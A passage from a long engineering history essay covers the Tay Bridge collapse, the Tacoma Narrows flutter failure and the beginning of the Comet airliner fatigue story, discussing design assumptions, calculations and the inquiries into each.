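| 30 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 14.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The Open University's *Expert evidence* reports Law's calculation that the pier would topple at a wind pressure of about 32.7 pounds per square foot with a train on the bridge and 36.4 without. A train lowers the toppling pressure because the extra wind it catches outweighs the steadying effect of its weight. The pier would therefore fall at 40 pounds, but at 10 pounds it has a factor of safety of more than 3, not far below the 4 to 5 that Martin gives as normal for the time.

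These figures are for a pier that behaves as one rigid block, and they leave out the effect of the bolts at its base. Law warned that the real piers were far from rigid because the struts and ties fitted poorly.

The Board of Trade's proof test could not have exposed the missing allowance for wind, because the load was mostly vertical and the weather was good. In February 1878 the Board's inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, ran six locomotives weighing over 400 tons in total across the bridge at 40 miles per hour. Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, report that he measured little effect on the piers. Hutchinson wrote that he would like to return and watch a train cross in a high wind, but the Board approved the bridge without waiting for him to do so.

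Ordinary service had not tested the bridge much against strong wind either. Martin and MacLeod (2004), in *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited*, searched the records of a weather station about three miles away, where observers noted the wind twice a day. Of 1,696 readings during the bridge's life, only one was stronger than force 9 on the Beaufort scale, a strong gale, and the observer took that one an hour and three-quarters after the collapse. Stronger winds may have occurred between readings, but the bridge had probably faced very few.

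### How the piers gave way

Martin and MacLeod built a computer model of one pier, loaded it with a train and a side wind, and allowed the columns to lift off their base. In the model, the column facing the wind began to lift at a wind speed of about 53 miles per hour, just as the near legs of a chair rise when someone pushes its top sideways. The bolts at the column's foot reached only into the top two courses of masonry, so the column lifted those stones with it. Photographs of the wreck show masonry lifted in this way.

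Once that column had lifted, the ties had to carry more of the wind load. In the model, they broke at a wind speed of 66 miles per hour using the lowest strength measured in tests, or 68 using the average. The greatest load was in the second tier from the bottom.

*Wind Theory* describes what could have followed, though Martin does not present it as an established account. In this sequence, the first tie to break passes its load to the one above, and the failure runs up to the top of the pier. The six columns then act as two separate groups of three, with about a third of the original sideways stiffness. The pier sways until a column on the sheltered side is crushed, and the girders and train topple.

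Bouch believed each tie could bear 32.5 tons. After the disaster, David Kirkaldy, who ran a testing laboratory in London, pulled salvaged ties, with their fastenings attached, until they broke. *Wind Theory* gives an average strength of 24.1 tons, and the 2004 paper gives 22.2 tons for five assemblies.

The weakest parts were the lugs, the columns' cast-iron projections, to which the ties were bolted. The foundry cast the bolt holes with a taper, 1.25 inches wide on one face and 1.125 on the other, because a tapered plug was easier to pull out of the mould. Nobody drilled them straight. Each bolt therefore pressed on one edge of its hole and bent the lug as well as pulling on it. If the pull acts a distance e from the middle of a lug of depth c, the greatest stress rises by a factor of 1 + 6e/c. Martin and MacLeod calculate that a lug with straight holes would have borne 59 tons. An offset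 of 0.28c is enough to explain the fall to 22.2 tons.

Even if the holes had been drilled, the ties would not have been as strong as Bouch assumed. When Kirkaldy tested ties without lugs, they broke at their own bolt holes at an average of 25.6 tons. The load in a tie grows at least as fast as the square of the wind speed. If ties with a strength of 22.2 tons broke at 68 miles per hour, ties with a strength of 25.6 tons would have broken by about 73 miles per hour, and ties with the full 32.5 tons by about 82. One modern reconstruction puts the gusts that night at 80 miles per hour.

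### The two reports of the inquiry

The court of inquiry consisted of Henry Rothery, a lawyer with a degree in mathematics who investigated shipwrecks for the government, and two engineers, Yolland and William Barlow. They agreed that the bridge fell because the cross-bracing and its fastenings were too weak for the gale. They also criticised the fitting of the piers, the supervision of the foundry and the bridge's maintenance. Foundry workers had filled holes in some castings with a paste of beeswax, rosin, iron filings and lampblack, which looked like metal when rubbed with a stone.

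Yolland and Barlow signed a 12-page report that blamed no individual. Rothery wrote his own 56-page report, in which he called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained" and held Bouch mainly responsible. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports*, published in July 1880, stressed that the three men reached nearly the same conclusions. They disagreed about what such an inquiry should mention, and Yolland and Barlow thought that blame lay outside their task.

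Yolland also had a reason to avoid the subject, because he was judging a design on which he had advised Bouch to ignore the wind, if only for shorter girders. Robert Shiels examines this in *A conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge disaster inquiry* (2022). According to Martin's site, Shiels concluded that Yolland's membership of the inquiry was a procedural error. Bouch died within months of the verdict.

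### The case for fatigue

Lewis and Reynolds, materials engineers at the Open University, think that trains had badly damaged the bridge before the storm. In their account, a slight misalignment of the track made trains lurch as they entered the high girders, which made the piers sway. The movement loosened the joints, which allowed more movement, and fatigue cracks grew in the lugs until many lugs broke on the evening of the collapse.

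The evidence that the bridge swayed is good. Men who painted and repaired it in the summer of 1879 told the inquiry that it shook whenever a train crossed, and their testimony suggests that the top of a pier moved sideways by two to three inches. Henry Noble, the bricklayer whom Bouch employed to inspect the bridge, had heard ties rattling in October 1878. He hammered pieces of iron into the loose joints, perhaps 150 in all, and did not tell Bouch.

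The evidence for cracks is weaker. Lewis and Reynolds enlarged photographs of the wreck and found lines on a broken lug that might mark the stages of a growing crack. They also found about six lugs that had only partly broken. Many of the cast-iron exhibits can no longer be examined because they were lost in the bombing of London in 1940.

Their argument also relies on Baker, who inspected walls, windows and signal boxes near the bridge and concluded that the wind pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds per square foot. That is less than half of what Law's rigid pier could resist. The inquiry rejected this estimate because those places were more sheltered than the high girders.

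Part of this dispute is about how much pressure a given wind exerts. Both sides accept that witnesses described a wind of force 10 or 11. Lewis and Reynolds convert this to between 10.5 and 14 pounds per square foot, whereas Martin and MacLeod put the pressure on the bridge at 28 pounds at the top of force 10 and 36 at the top of force 11. The physicist George Stokes had told the inquiry that the pressures usually quoted for wind had to be multiplied by between 1.4 and 2 to give the full force on a structure. Applying this correction to the lower figures would close much of the gap.

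In their 2004 reply, Martin and MacLeod estimated that trains had loaded the lugs about 74,000 times. A similar modern cast iron survives about a million cycles at 47 per cent of its breaking load, even when the load reverses each time. The load in these ties did not reverse. Martin and MacLeod also calculated that gusts had used up only 7 per cent of the lugs' fatigue life.

In 2011 Lewis and a colleague, Colin Gagg, objected that thick castings can have a fatigue limit as low as 34 per cent. Martin then recalculated those numbers, and *Fatigue Theory*, on his site, gives the results. He now estimates about 370,000 cycles from trains and 16 per cent damage from gusts, or 62 per cent if the fatigue limit is 33 per cent. He also assumes that a lug's strength was 40 tons, midway between the theoretical 59 and the 22.2 that Kirkaldy measured, which makes fatigue look less likely. On the same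 page he raises the wind pressure for force 10, with gusts, to 65 pounds, more than twice the 2004 figure.

Fatigue may well have weakened some lugs, but wind can explain the collapse without it. The strengths Kirkaldy measured were low enough for a force 10 wind to break the ties. His samples had also been through the same two years of traffic, so his measurements may already include some fatigue damage.

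### Extrapolation or bad workmanship

The choice of 10 pounds per square foot is a clear case of extrapolation. Airy's average was for a 1,600-foot span and Yolland's advice was for girders of up to 200 feet, and Bouch's final design matched neither. The inquiry thought better workmanship might have saved the bridge that night. But even a perfectly rigid pier with a train on it would have toppled at about 33 pounds, less than the pressures French and American engineers designed for.

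The weak lugs are a different matter, because there Bouch gave up a detail that had worked in order to save money. At Belah, the diagonal ties were fixed to strong cross-girders machined to fit the columns. In a letter of January 1875, Bouch noted that Edgar Gilkes, whose company built the Tay Bridge, leaned towards using Belah's column joints again. Bouch later told the inquiry that Belah's style of bracing cost much more. The Open University's *Mechanical tests by David Kirkaldy* points out that testing the lugs before construction would have revealed their weakness. Kirkaldy had tested only the wrought iron.

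If Lewis and Reynolds are right, the wind figure matters less, but Bouch still went beyond experience in another way. They note that Belah's closely spaced piers carried light girders and little traffic, while the Tay had heavy girders and a growing coal trade. A few days of locomotive trials could not show how two years of that traffic would affect the joints.

The Tay is also harder to excuse than the steel column, because Bouch knew that wind pushed on bridges and had himself used a figure for it three times as high.

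### The 56-pound rule

Yolland and Barlow recommended that the Board of Trade establish a rule for wind pressure, though Rothery thought engineers should settle one among themselves. The Board appointed a committee that included Yolland, Barlow and Stokes. The committee's report was still awaited in June 1881, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament.

The committee studied wind records from Bidston Observatory, on an exposed hill near Liverpool, and recommended that railway bridges be designed for 56 pounds per square foot. It added a factor of safety of 4, or 2 where only the weight of the structure kept it from toppling. The dock treatise later called 56 pounds "undoubtedly excessive", and the committee recognised that 30 to 40 pounds would overturn railway carriages, which rarely happened. Under the new rule, a pier like those under the high girders would have had to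 withstand 112 pounds before it toppled, more than three times the figure Law calculated for Bouch's piers.

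## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge and wind-driven twisting

Unlike Bouch at the Tay, the engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge allowed plenty for the sideways push of the wind. According to a 2018 article in the structural engineering magazine STRUCTURE, they designed it for winds of 120 miles per hour. It fell in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, which pushes only about an eighth as hard. The steady push did little harm, but the wind also set the roadway twisting, and the twisting grew until the bridge broke up.

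### How heavy cables replaced deep trusses

A suspension bridge hangs its roadway from cables slung between towers. A cable has no fixed shape, so a heavy truck pulls it down most at the point where the truck stands. In Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn't Collapse*, the bridge engineer Frank Mondello compares this to running a finger along a clothes line. Engineers usually spread the load with a stiffening truss, a long frame of steel triangles, along each side of the roadway.

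Until the early twentieth century, engineers calculated how strong this truss had to be by assuming that the cables kept their shape under traffic and the truss resisted all the bending from an uneven load. According to STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022), the last major bridge designed this way was New York's Williamsburg Bridge of 1903, with trusses 40 feet deep.

The Austrian engineer Josef Melan took the movement of the cables into account. In his *deflection theory*, the cables and the deck resist a load together, and the cables contribute more as the bridge gets longer and heavier. Leon Moisseiff, an engineer working for New York City, translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909.

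The cables resist because the weight of the bridge keeps them taut. A clothes line heavy with wet washing moves less when a bird lands on it than an empty line does. If a bridge weighs w per foot, spans a length L and has cables that sag by d in the middle, the horizontal pull in the cables is

H = wL²/8d

For the Tacoma Narrows Bridge this comes to about 24 million pounds. Suppose traffic then presses down on one half of the span and the other half is correspondingly lighter. Deflection theory gives the distance v that the deck sinks at each point:

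EI v″″ − H v″ = p

Here p is the extra load per foot, and EI is the bending stiffness of the girders or trusses, as in the column formula. The first term is their resistance to bending. The second is the taut cables' resistance to changing shape, which depends on v″, the sharpness of the curve.

Song, Kim and colleagues used both quantities in a computer simulation of the bridge, described in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2022). Their figures imply that the cables resist a load that varies smoothly along the span about 68 times as strongly as the girders do. Trusses 25 feet deep would have been roughly ten times as stiff as the eight-foot girders that Moisseiff chose, but would have reduced the sinking under such a load by only about 11 per cent. Trusses matter more when the load sits on a short stretch of deck. Even so, a designer who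 saw these numbers had good reason to think deep trusses a waste of steel.

The theory was also well tested. In experiments on models at the University of California, published in 1933, its predictions were almost exact for the cables and correct to within about 10 per cent for bending in the truss.

But the theory covered only steady loads. Its equation has no terms for mass, time or damping, so it gives the position where the deck comes to rest under a steady load. An engineer can't use it to predict whether the deck will keep moving or whether the movement will grow. Designers did allow for wind, but only as a force pushing the bridge sideways, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

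Moisseiff had a good theory of how a loaded deck sinks and bends, so a lack of theory alone does not explain the collapse. The theory was used with an empirical rule, which assumed that a deck stiff enough for traffic and a steady side wind would also move little enough in the wind to be safe. Engineers had tried that rule only on wider, deeper or heavier bridges.

### A narrower and shallower deck

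Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, first designed the bridge with 25-foot trusses and priced it at $11 million. The state needed funding from the Public Works Administration (PWA), a federal agency that paid for construction during the Depression. Moisseiff told the agency he could cut the price to $7 million. Accounts differ on how he got the work. WSDOT writes that the PWA required the state to hire him, but the agency's head denied favouring anyone. Eldridge wrote that Moisseiff had gone to Washington, D.C., and offered the agency a cheaper bridge.

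Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel plate girders eight feet deep. The table uses WSDOT's dimensions.

| Bridge | Main span | Width | Depth of truss or girder | Width to span | Depth to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 90 ft | 25 ft | 1 to 47 | 1 to 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 74 ft | 11 ft | 1 to 31 | 1 to 209 |
| Eldridge's design for Tacoma (1938) | 2,600 ft | 39 ft | 25 ft | 1 to 67 | 1 to 104 |
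| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | 2,800 ft | 39 ft | 8 ft | 1 to 72 | 1 to 350 |

The Golden Gate Bridge and the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931 without a stiffening truss, both had longer spans than the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but its proportions were outside engineers' experience. Traffic surveys justified only two lanes, so Eldridge's deck would have been almost as narrow as Moisseiff's, and the greatest change Moisseiff made was to the depth. Moisseiff's main span also weighed less than a third as much as the Golden Gate's.

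Moisseiff argued that he could get the necessary stiffness in other ways. He shortened the side spans and flattened the cables to a sag of a twelfth of the span instead of a tenth. By the formula for H, the smaller sag raises the pull in the cables by about a fifth for the same span and weight. These changes did make the bridge stiffer against steady loads.

Three engineers reviewed the design for the state in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses and wrote that they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They recognised that the ratio of width to span had no precedent but said it "should give no concern". They believed a bridge could be made narrower until it bent far enough sideways in the wind to frighten drivers, and that this span could have been considerably longer at the same width.

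T. L. Condron, who reviewed the plans separately, was less comfortable with them. He did not consider himself qualified to check the design of a long suspension bridge, but he objected to its unusual narrowness and urged the state to consider widening the roadway from 26 feet to 30 before awarding the contract. Condron had gone to Berkeley to ask a professor about the model tests, and was told he could rely on Moisseiff's figures for sideways bending. Those figures may well have been right, but the bridge failed by twisting.

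Condron concluded that the design was probably sound despite its width, which made his advice easy to set aside. The state adopted all of Moisseiff's changes and kept the 39-foot width, over Eldridge's objections. Both reviews deferred to Moisseiff's reputation, although, according to STRUCTURE, he had never before been chief designer of a suspension bridge.

### Earlier bridges that moved in the wind

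WSDOT counts ten suspension bridges that storms destroyed or badly damaged between 1818 and 1889, seven in Europe and three in the United States. One of the largest was Charles Ellet's bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling, which a windstorm destroyed in 1854, according to a letter in American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* (2009).

John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied these failures and called storms the greatest enemies of suspension bridges. He summed up his precautions as "Weight, Girders, Trusses, and Stays" (Petroski, 2007). The weight steadied the deck against gusts, while the girders and trusses helped it keep its shape. The stays, diagonal cables from the towers to the roadway, restrained any motion that began.

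Later designers gave up these precautions one by one. In the early twentieth century they left out the stays but kept wide, heavy decks and deep trusses. In the 1930s they replaced the trusses with shallow girders, and on quiet roads they made the decks narrow and light as well. The bridge historian David Billington, quoted by WSDOT, found that designers of that period showed almost no awareness that wind could move a deck up and down. They blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

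They also thought the old bridges were too small to matter. The official investigation later concluded that nobody had expected the forces that destroyed "much lighter and shorter" bridges to affect one as large as Tacoma. Although Tacoma had a much longer span than the bridges that had failed, its design moved back towards their flexibility.

Two bridges finished in 1939, the Bronx-Whitestone and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, had also provided more recent warnings. Moisseiff told the state that he had seen similar but smaller movements in both. He apparently had no suggestions for reducing them. The Deer Isle Bridge survived, but Invention & Technology reports that engineers have had to brace it repeatedly.

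The deck at Tacoma began to move while workers were still building it, and some of them became seasick. Moisseiff told the contractors the movement was not a problem. David Glenn, the PWA's field engineer, refused to approve the finished bridge because of what he called faults in the design, but his superiors overruled him.

After the bridge opened on 1 July 1940, drivers saw cars ahead of them disappear behind waves in the roadway. Observers recorded movements of four feet in winds of only 3 to 4 miles per hour, according to the 2018 article in STRUCTURE, but at other times the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles per hour. This suggested that the wind was not simply pushing the deck, since stronger winds should then have moved it more.

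Eldridge told a newspaper that the motion was harmless. He argued that the span could rise and fall ten feet or more as the temperature changed, so a four-foot bounce could not strain it. But he was comparing a slow movement of the whole span with rapid waves, which bend the deck more sharply for the same height.

The state tried several remedies, including hydraulic buffers at the towers and short diagonal ties between the cables and the middle of the deck. Engineers also anchored the side spans to concrete blocks with cables, which snapped in the first windstorm. Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel and suggested either drilling holes in the girders to let the wind through or covering them with rounded shields. The state chose the shields and had ordered the steel by early November.

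### The morning of 7 November 1940

The wind rose from 38 miles per hour early that morning to 42 by ten o'clock. The roadway was moving in waves, about 37 times a minute, with its two edges rising and falling together. Shortly after ten, a metal band that tied the north cable to the middle of the deck slipped, and the motion changed. The two halves of the main span began to twist in opposite directions about the centre line. Farquharson timed this motion with a stopwatch at 12 cycles a minute. The roadway tilted by as much as 45 degrees each way, and its edges moved up and down through about 28 feet.

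Leonard Coatsworth, a newspaper reporter, left his car on the bridge and crawled to safety. Farquharson tried to rescue a dog from the car, but the dog bit him and later fell with the bridge. At 11:02 a 600-foot length of roadway fell into the water, and almost all the rest of the main span followed about six minutes later.

Timing the bridge's twisting from the famous film may give the wrong speed. In a 2015 article published by the American Institute of Physics, Olson, Wolf and Hook found that the usual video versions run 50% faster than the real motion because technicians misjudged the speed of the original camera.

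### How a steady wind feeds a twist

*Flutter* is motion that grows because the moving structure draws energy from a steady wind. Green and Unruh's *Tacoma Bridge Failure* compares it to the vibration of a violin string, which a steady pull of the bow keeps going.

Tacoma's deck had the cross-section of a wide letter H, with a solid girder on each side of the roadway. Green and Unruh explain the wind's effect on this shape using a model by the engineer Allan Larsen. When the deck swings through the level position with its windward edge rising, the wind breaks away from the top of the windward girder and rolls up into a vortex, a spinning pocket of low pressure, above that side of the road. The low pressure pulls the edge upwards, in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to the twist.

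The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind's speed. If it reaches the far side after the deck has started to swing back, it pulls up on the far edge while that edge is already rising. When the deck passes through level again, a new vortex forms underneath the windward edge and the process repeats upside down. The twisting therefore changes the wind's force on the deck in a way that increases the twisting.

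In a slightly slower wind the vortex stays too long on the windward side, where it pulls up on an edge that is now going down and takes energy out of the motion. In Larsen's model, gains and losses balance when the vortex takes exactly one cycle of twisting to cross. For a deck of width B, a wind speed U and a twisting frequency f, this means 4B/U = 1/f, or

U = 4fB

For a deck 39 feet wide that twists at 0.2 cycles a second, the critical speed is about 31 feet per second, or 21 miles per hour. The wind was blowing twice as fast on the day of the collapse. At that speed, a vortex needed about 2.5 seconds to cross the deck, half of a five-second cycle, so it left just as the next one formed. Song and colleagues calculated the airflow and the movement of the whole span together and found a critical speed between 18 and 20 miles per hour.

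The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of Condron's wider roadway. If the twisting frequency had stayed the same, another four feet would have raised the critical speed to about 23.5 miles per hour. Condron was right that the deck was too narrow, but the widening he proposed was much too small.

Letting air through the girders would probably have helped more. Green and Unruh report that in Larsen's simulations, perforated girders prevented the vortices from forming and raised the critical speed severalfold. This supports Farquharson's suggestion of adding holes and fits the opinion of engineers consulted by WSDOT, who think Eldridge's bridge, with its open trusses, would have survived.

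### The equation of motion

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce flutter to a single equation for the angle of twist, θ:

θ″ + (b − a) θ′ + ω²θ = 0

The first term, θ″, is the acceleration of the twist. The last term is the pull of the cables and deck back towards level, where ω is 2π times the natural twisting frequency. The middle term depends on θ′, the speed of the twisting. Here b is the bridge's own damping, the friction in its joints and materials that removes energy from the motion. The wind's contribution is a, which is how strongly the air pushes in the direction the deck is already turning, and it changes with wind speed. The zero on the right means that no outside force pushes the deck in a rhythm independent of the deck's own motion.

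The solution is a swing whose size changes in proportion to

e^((a − b)t/2)

where t is time. While a is smaller than b, any twist dies away. Above the critical speed a is larger, so the net damping b − a is negative, and even a tiny twist grows without a stronger gust to drive it. Suppose each five-second cycle is just 1 per cent larger than the one before. The twist then doubles in a little under six minutes.

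A factor of safety on strength gives little protection against this kind of growth. If the stress in the girders is proportional to the twist, making them twice as strong lets the twist double only once more before they fail, which takes six minutes in this example. The bridge had to be either stiff enough to raise the critical speed above any wind it would meet, or shaped so that the wind did not amplify the twist.

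The equation is a simplification, because at large angles the forces no longer grow in proportion to the motion. But according to Green and Unruh, wind-tunnel tests made just after the collapse showed the equation's main feature, damping that changes from positive to negative at a critical wind speed and becomes more negative as the wind rises further.

### The resonance explanation

For decades, physics textbooks used the bridge as an example of resonance, in which an outside force pushes in time with an object's natural swing, as when a parent pushes a child on a playground swing. The New York Times suggested this explanation two days after the collapse. Wind has no regular rhythm of its own, so some textbooks attributed the rhythm to vortices, which break away alternately from the top and bottom of a blunt object even when the object is still.

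The frequency of these vortices is easy to estimate:

f = SU/D

U is the wind speed and D the depth of the object facing the wind. S, the Strouhal number, depends on the object's shape and is about 0.11 for this deck. A wind of 42 miles per hour is 61.6 feet per second, and the girders were eight feet deep, so

f = 0.11 × 61.6 / 8 ≈ 0.85 cycles a second

K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan, engineers who challenged the textbooks in a 1991 paper, rounded the vortex frequency to 1 cycle a second. The bridge was twisting at 0.2 cycles a second, so the vortices would have pushed it four or five times during each twist, and most of the pushes would have cancelled out. The vortices would have matched the bridge's twisting frequency only in a wind of about 10 miles per hour.

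Billah and Scanlan's second argument, which Petroski (1991) also sets out in *Still Twisting*, is based on Farquharson's later wind-tunnel tests. The model's up-and-down motion reached a limit as the wind speed increased, but its twisting did not, whereas a resonance should be strongest near one wind speed and weaken beyond it. The twisting deck itself produced the vortices that drove the fatal motion, so they had the same frequency as the twist.

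Resonance explains the bouncing that gave the bridge its nickname, Galloping Gertie, better than it explains the twisting. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, vortices from the deck synchronized with one of its natural up-and-down waves, which grew and then levelled off. The simulated waves had a frequency of 0.78 cycles a second, somewhat above the 0.60 to 0.63 that observers recorded, but a much closer match than for the twisting.

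### The 1941 report and what came after

The federal government asked three engineers to investigate the collapse: Othmar Ammann, a leading designer of suspension bridges; Theodore von Kármán, an authority on aerodynamics; and Glenn Woodruff. They published *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* in March 1941. STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 2* reprints their conclusions.

The investigators found that the materials and workmanship were good and that the bridge could safely resist all the steady forces that designers usually considered, including steady wind. It failed because it was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy from motion. They warned that a bridge stiff enough for steady forces might not be stiff enough for dynamic ones. They doubted that stays or other additions could have made up for the flexibility, and found some evidence that the rounded shields would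 have made the twisting worse.

The board did not blame Moisseiff, and it considered the federal agencies justified in trusting such experienced consultants. Ammann, a board member, was not impartial, because he had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge with Moisseiff as his consultant. That bridge had the same kind of girders and had also moved in the wind.

The report's account of the twisting has held up fairly well. The board recognised that in stronger winds a twist tends to grow once it has begun, though it could not explain how the air supplied the energy. Larsen's model explains much of this, but Green and Unruh found that the model does not match the measured damping well in winds far above the critical speed.

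The board attributed the bouncing to random turbulence and thought resonance with vortices very improbable. Petroski notes that von Kármán himself had favoured vortices. Later engineers have largely accepted vortices as the cause of the bouncing, while rejecting them as the cause of the collapse.

Researchers still disagree about why the bouncing turned into twisting. Winds well above 21 miles per hour had hit the bridge before that morning without making it twist this way, so something else must have changed. The board thought the slipping band probably started the twist, which is plausible because the ties there had kept the cables and deck from moving past each other.

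Other researchers have looked for the trigger of the twisting in the structure itself. The mathematician P. J. McKenna suggested that the hangers went slack and changed how the bridge swung, but Farquharson, who walked out on the twisting deck, reported that the hangers were not slack. Arioli and Gazzola calculated that a large enough bounce can turn into a twist even without wind. In their model, the waves seen that morning would need about 82 million joules of energy to turn into twisting.

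Song and colleagues tested that idea by adding the wind to Arioli and Gazzola's model of the structure. The twist began to grow rapidly when the bouncing had only about a hundredth of that energy. It grew even when they prevented the deck from bouncing, and stopped growing when they removed the wind. These results strongly favour flutter, but they do not settle what triggered it on the real bridge, because the simulation included neither a slipping band nor the bridge's own damping, which would have slowed the growth.

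### Wind-tunnel testing

Aircraft engineers already knew about flutter. Theodore Theodorsen had published a theory of it for wings in 1934, but according to the 2018 article in STRUCTURE, engineers made little use of it for bridges until Scanlan's work in 1971. Wings are smooth and thin, so bridge engineers could not simply apply Theodorsen's results to an H-shaped deck and had to measure the forces on each shape.

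Engineers can use a small model to find the wind speed at which a real deck begins to flutter, because the start of flutter depends mainly on the unitless ratio U/(fB), where U is the wind speed, f is the twisting frequency and B is the deck's width. For Tacoma's deck the critical value is about 4, so a model section one foot wide that twists four times a second should begin to flutter at about 16 feet per second. The engineer then multiplies the measured ratio by the real deck's width and frequency to find its critical speed.

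The result applies only to the shape tested, and a poor model can give wrong results. Song and colleagues report that the 1941 board obtained a ratio of 4 from a section of the deck, but could not get a reasonable critical speed from a 1/234-scale model of the whole bridge.

Farquharson continued his experiments for about 15 years, and the designers of the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, used his results. They gave it open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck and steel grates in the roadway to let air through. According to Scanlan, research on bridge flutter slowed for about a dozen years after 1950, until engineers in Japan, North America and Europe took it up again in the early 1960s. The United States government now requires a wind-tunnel test of the preliminary design for every bridge built with federal money, according to WSDOT. Engineers still use deflection theory to calculate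 how a suspension bridge carries its loads, and they check its stability in the wind separately.

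## The Comet airliner and its misleading fatigue tests

De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to higher pressures than any regulator required, and later loaded part of it about 18,000 times before the skin failed. Two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights. The tests misled the company partly because the early high-pressure tests had made the test section more durable than the aircraft.

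### A thin cabin at high altitude

Jet engines work more efficiently high up, so the Comet had to cruise at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. Passengers could not breathe properly in air that thin, so the cabin was kept at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. At cruising height, the pressure inside was 8.25 psi higher than the pressure outside. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) puts this at about 50 per cent more than the difference in general use.

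The boiler formula, σ = pr/t, also gives the stress in an aircraft's skin. The Comet's cabin was 123 inches across and most of its skin was 0.028 inches thick, so its radius was about 2,200 times its thickness, compared with 84 times for a western river boiler. The formula gives a stress of about 18,000 psi at the cabin pressure of 8.25 psi. A river boiler would have needed steam at about 215 psi to reach the same stress. The true stress in most of the Comet's skin was lower, because hoops and lengthwise ribs inside it carried part of the load.

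De Havilland wanted the cabin to last for ten years, or about 10,000 flights. The pressure load on the cabin rose during each climb and fell during each descent, so every flight was one loading cycle. Wings go through many more cycles because every gust bends them. Some transport aircraft had lost wings to fatigue unexpectedly early, and by 1951 engineers accepted that they had to test wings under repeated loads, but they did not yet think cabins needed such tests.

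### How repeated loads break metal

A paper clip that survives one bend but snaps after several has failed by fatigue. In an aircraft's skin, a fatigue crack usually starts at a hole or scratch and grows slightly with each loading until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load and tears suddenly.

Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century by the 1950s, but Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published the usual formula for crack growth only in 1963:

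da/dN = A(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here a is the crack's length, N is the number of loadings and Δσ is the change in stress during each loading. Engineers find A and m by fitting test results, so this is also an empirical rule. In *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, the metallurgist Paul Withey (2019) fitted it to cracks measured in Comet cabins and found that m was about 5. Raising the stress by half therefore makes a crack grow about 7.6 (1.5⁵) times as fast, and doubling the stress makes it grow about 32 times as fast.

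If the stress is the same all along the crack's path, adding up the growth from a small starting flaw of length a₀ gives a life roughly proportional to

1 / (Δσ⁵ × a₀^1.5)

A flaw four times as long cuts the fatigue life to an eighth, so two cabins built from the same drawings can last for very different times. Engineers call this variation *scatter*. The Cohen inquiry thought that the longest-lived of a set of highly stressed structures would typically last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived.

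Windows and hatches make fatigue worse because the load that the missing metal would have carried passes around the opening and concentrates at the corners. A rivet hole near a corner raises the stress further. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, put the stress at the outer row of rivet holes around a Comet window at about 20,000 psi. They thought each hole might triple this locally, because widening its mouth to take a flush rivet head had left a sharp edge. The stress over a tiny area would then be about 60,000 psi, close to the roughly 65,000 psi at which the metal breaks.

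### The rule about twice the working pressure

British and international rules required that a cabin not stretch permanently at 1⅓ times its working pressure, and not burst below twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½ times its working pressure and tested it to twice. It did this partly to guard against a window or door blowing out, and partly because it believed that a cabin undamaged by twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set the requirements for British civil aircraft, shared this belief.

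The rule was partly reasonable. A cabin that survives twice its working pressure normally works at no more than about half its breaking stress, and metal lasts longer under less stress. Some materials, particularly steel, can bear a low enough stress indefinitely. Aluminium alloys generally cannot, and the rule took no account of how many flights the cabin would make. Engineers' experience also came from cabins with lower working pressures.

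A single large loading is also a poor way to find the highest stress. Aluminium stretches before it breaks, so an overloaded window corner stretches slightly and the metal around it takes up the load. The cabin can then pass the test even though the stress at the corner is high enough to start fatigue cracks.

De Havilland calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. The company did not think it could calculate the peak reliably and preferred to use tests. It built a 26-foot section of the front of the cabin and loaded it as follows, where P is the working pressure.

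| Period | Pressure | Number of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Between P and 2P | About 30 |
| During development | Slightly above P | About 2,000 |
| Summer 1953 | P | About 16,000 |

De Havilland meant the first 2,000 cycles to show that the cabin was a sound pressure vessel, not to measure its fatigue life. The company added the other 16,000 after British military and civil authorities began to draft rules for repeated pressure tests. The test ended in September 1953, after about 18,000 cycles, when a fatigue crack spread from a small defect at a window corner. At that time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and de Havilland concluded that the cabin was safe by an ample margin.

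The civil authorities' draft of June 1953 proposed a more demanding test of 15,000 loadings to 1¼ times the working pressure, with the extra quarter as an allowance for scatter. If cracks grow with the fifth power of stress, each of those loadings does about as much damage as three at the working pressure, so the proposed test was nearly three times as severe as de Havilland's.

### The losses off Elba and Naples

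On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, as it climbed through 27,000 feet, a radio message broke off mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

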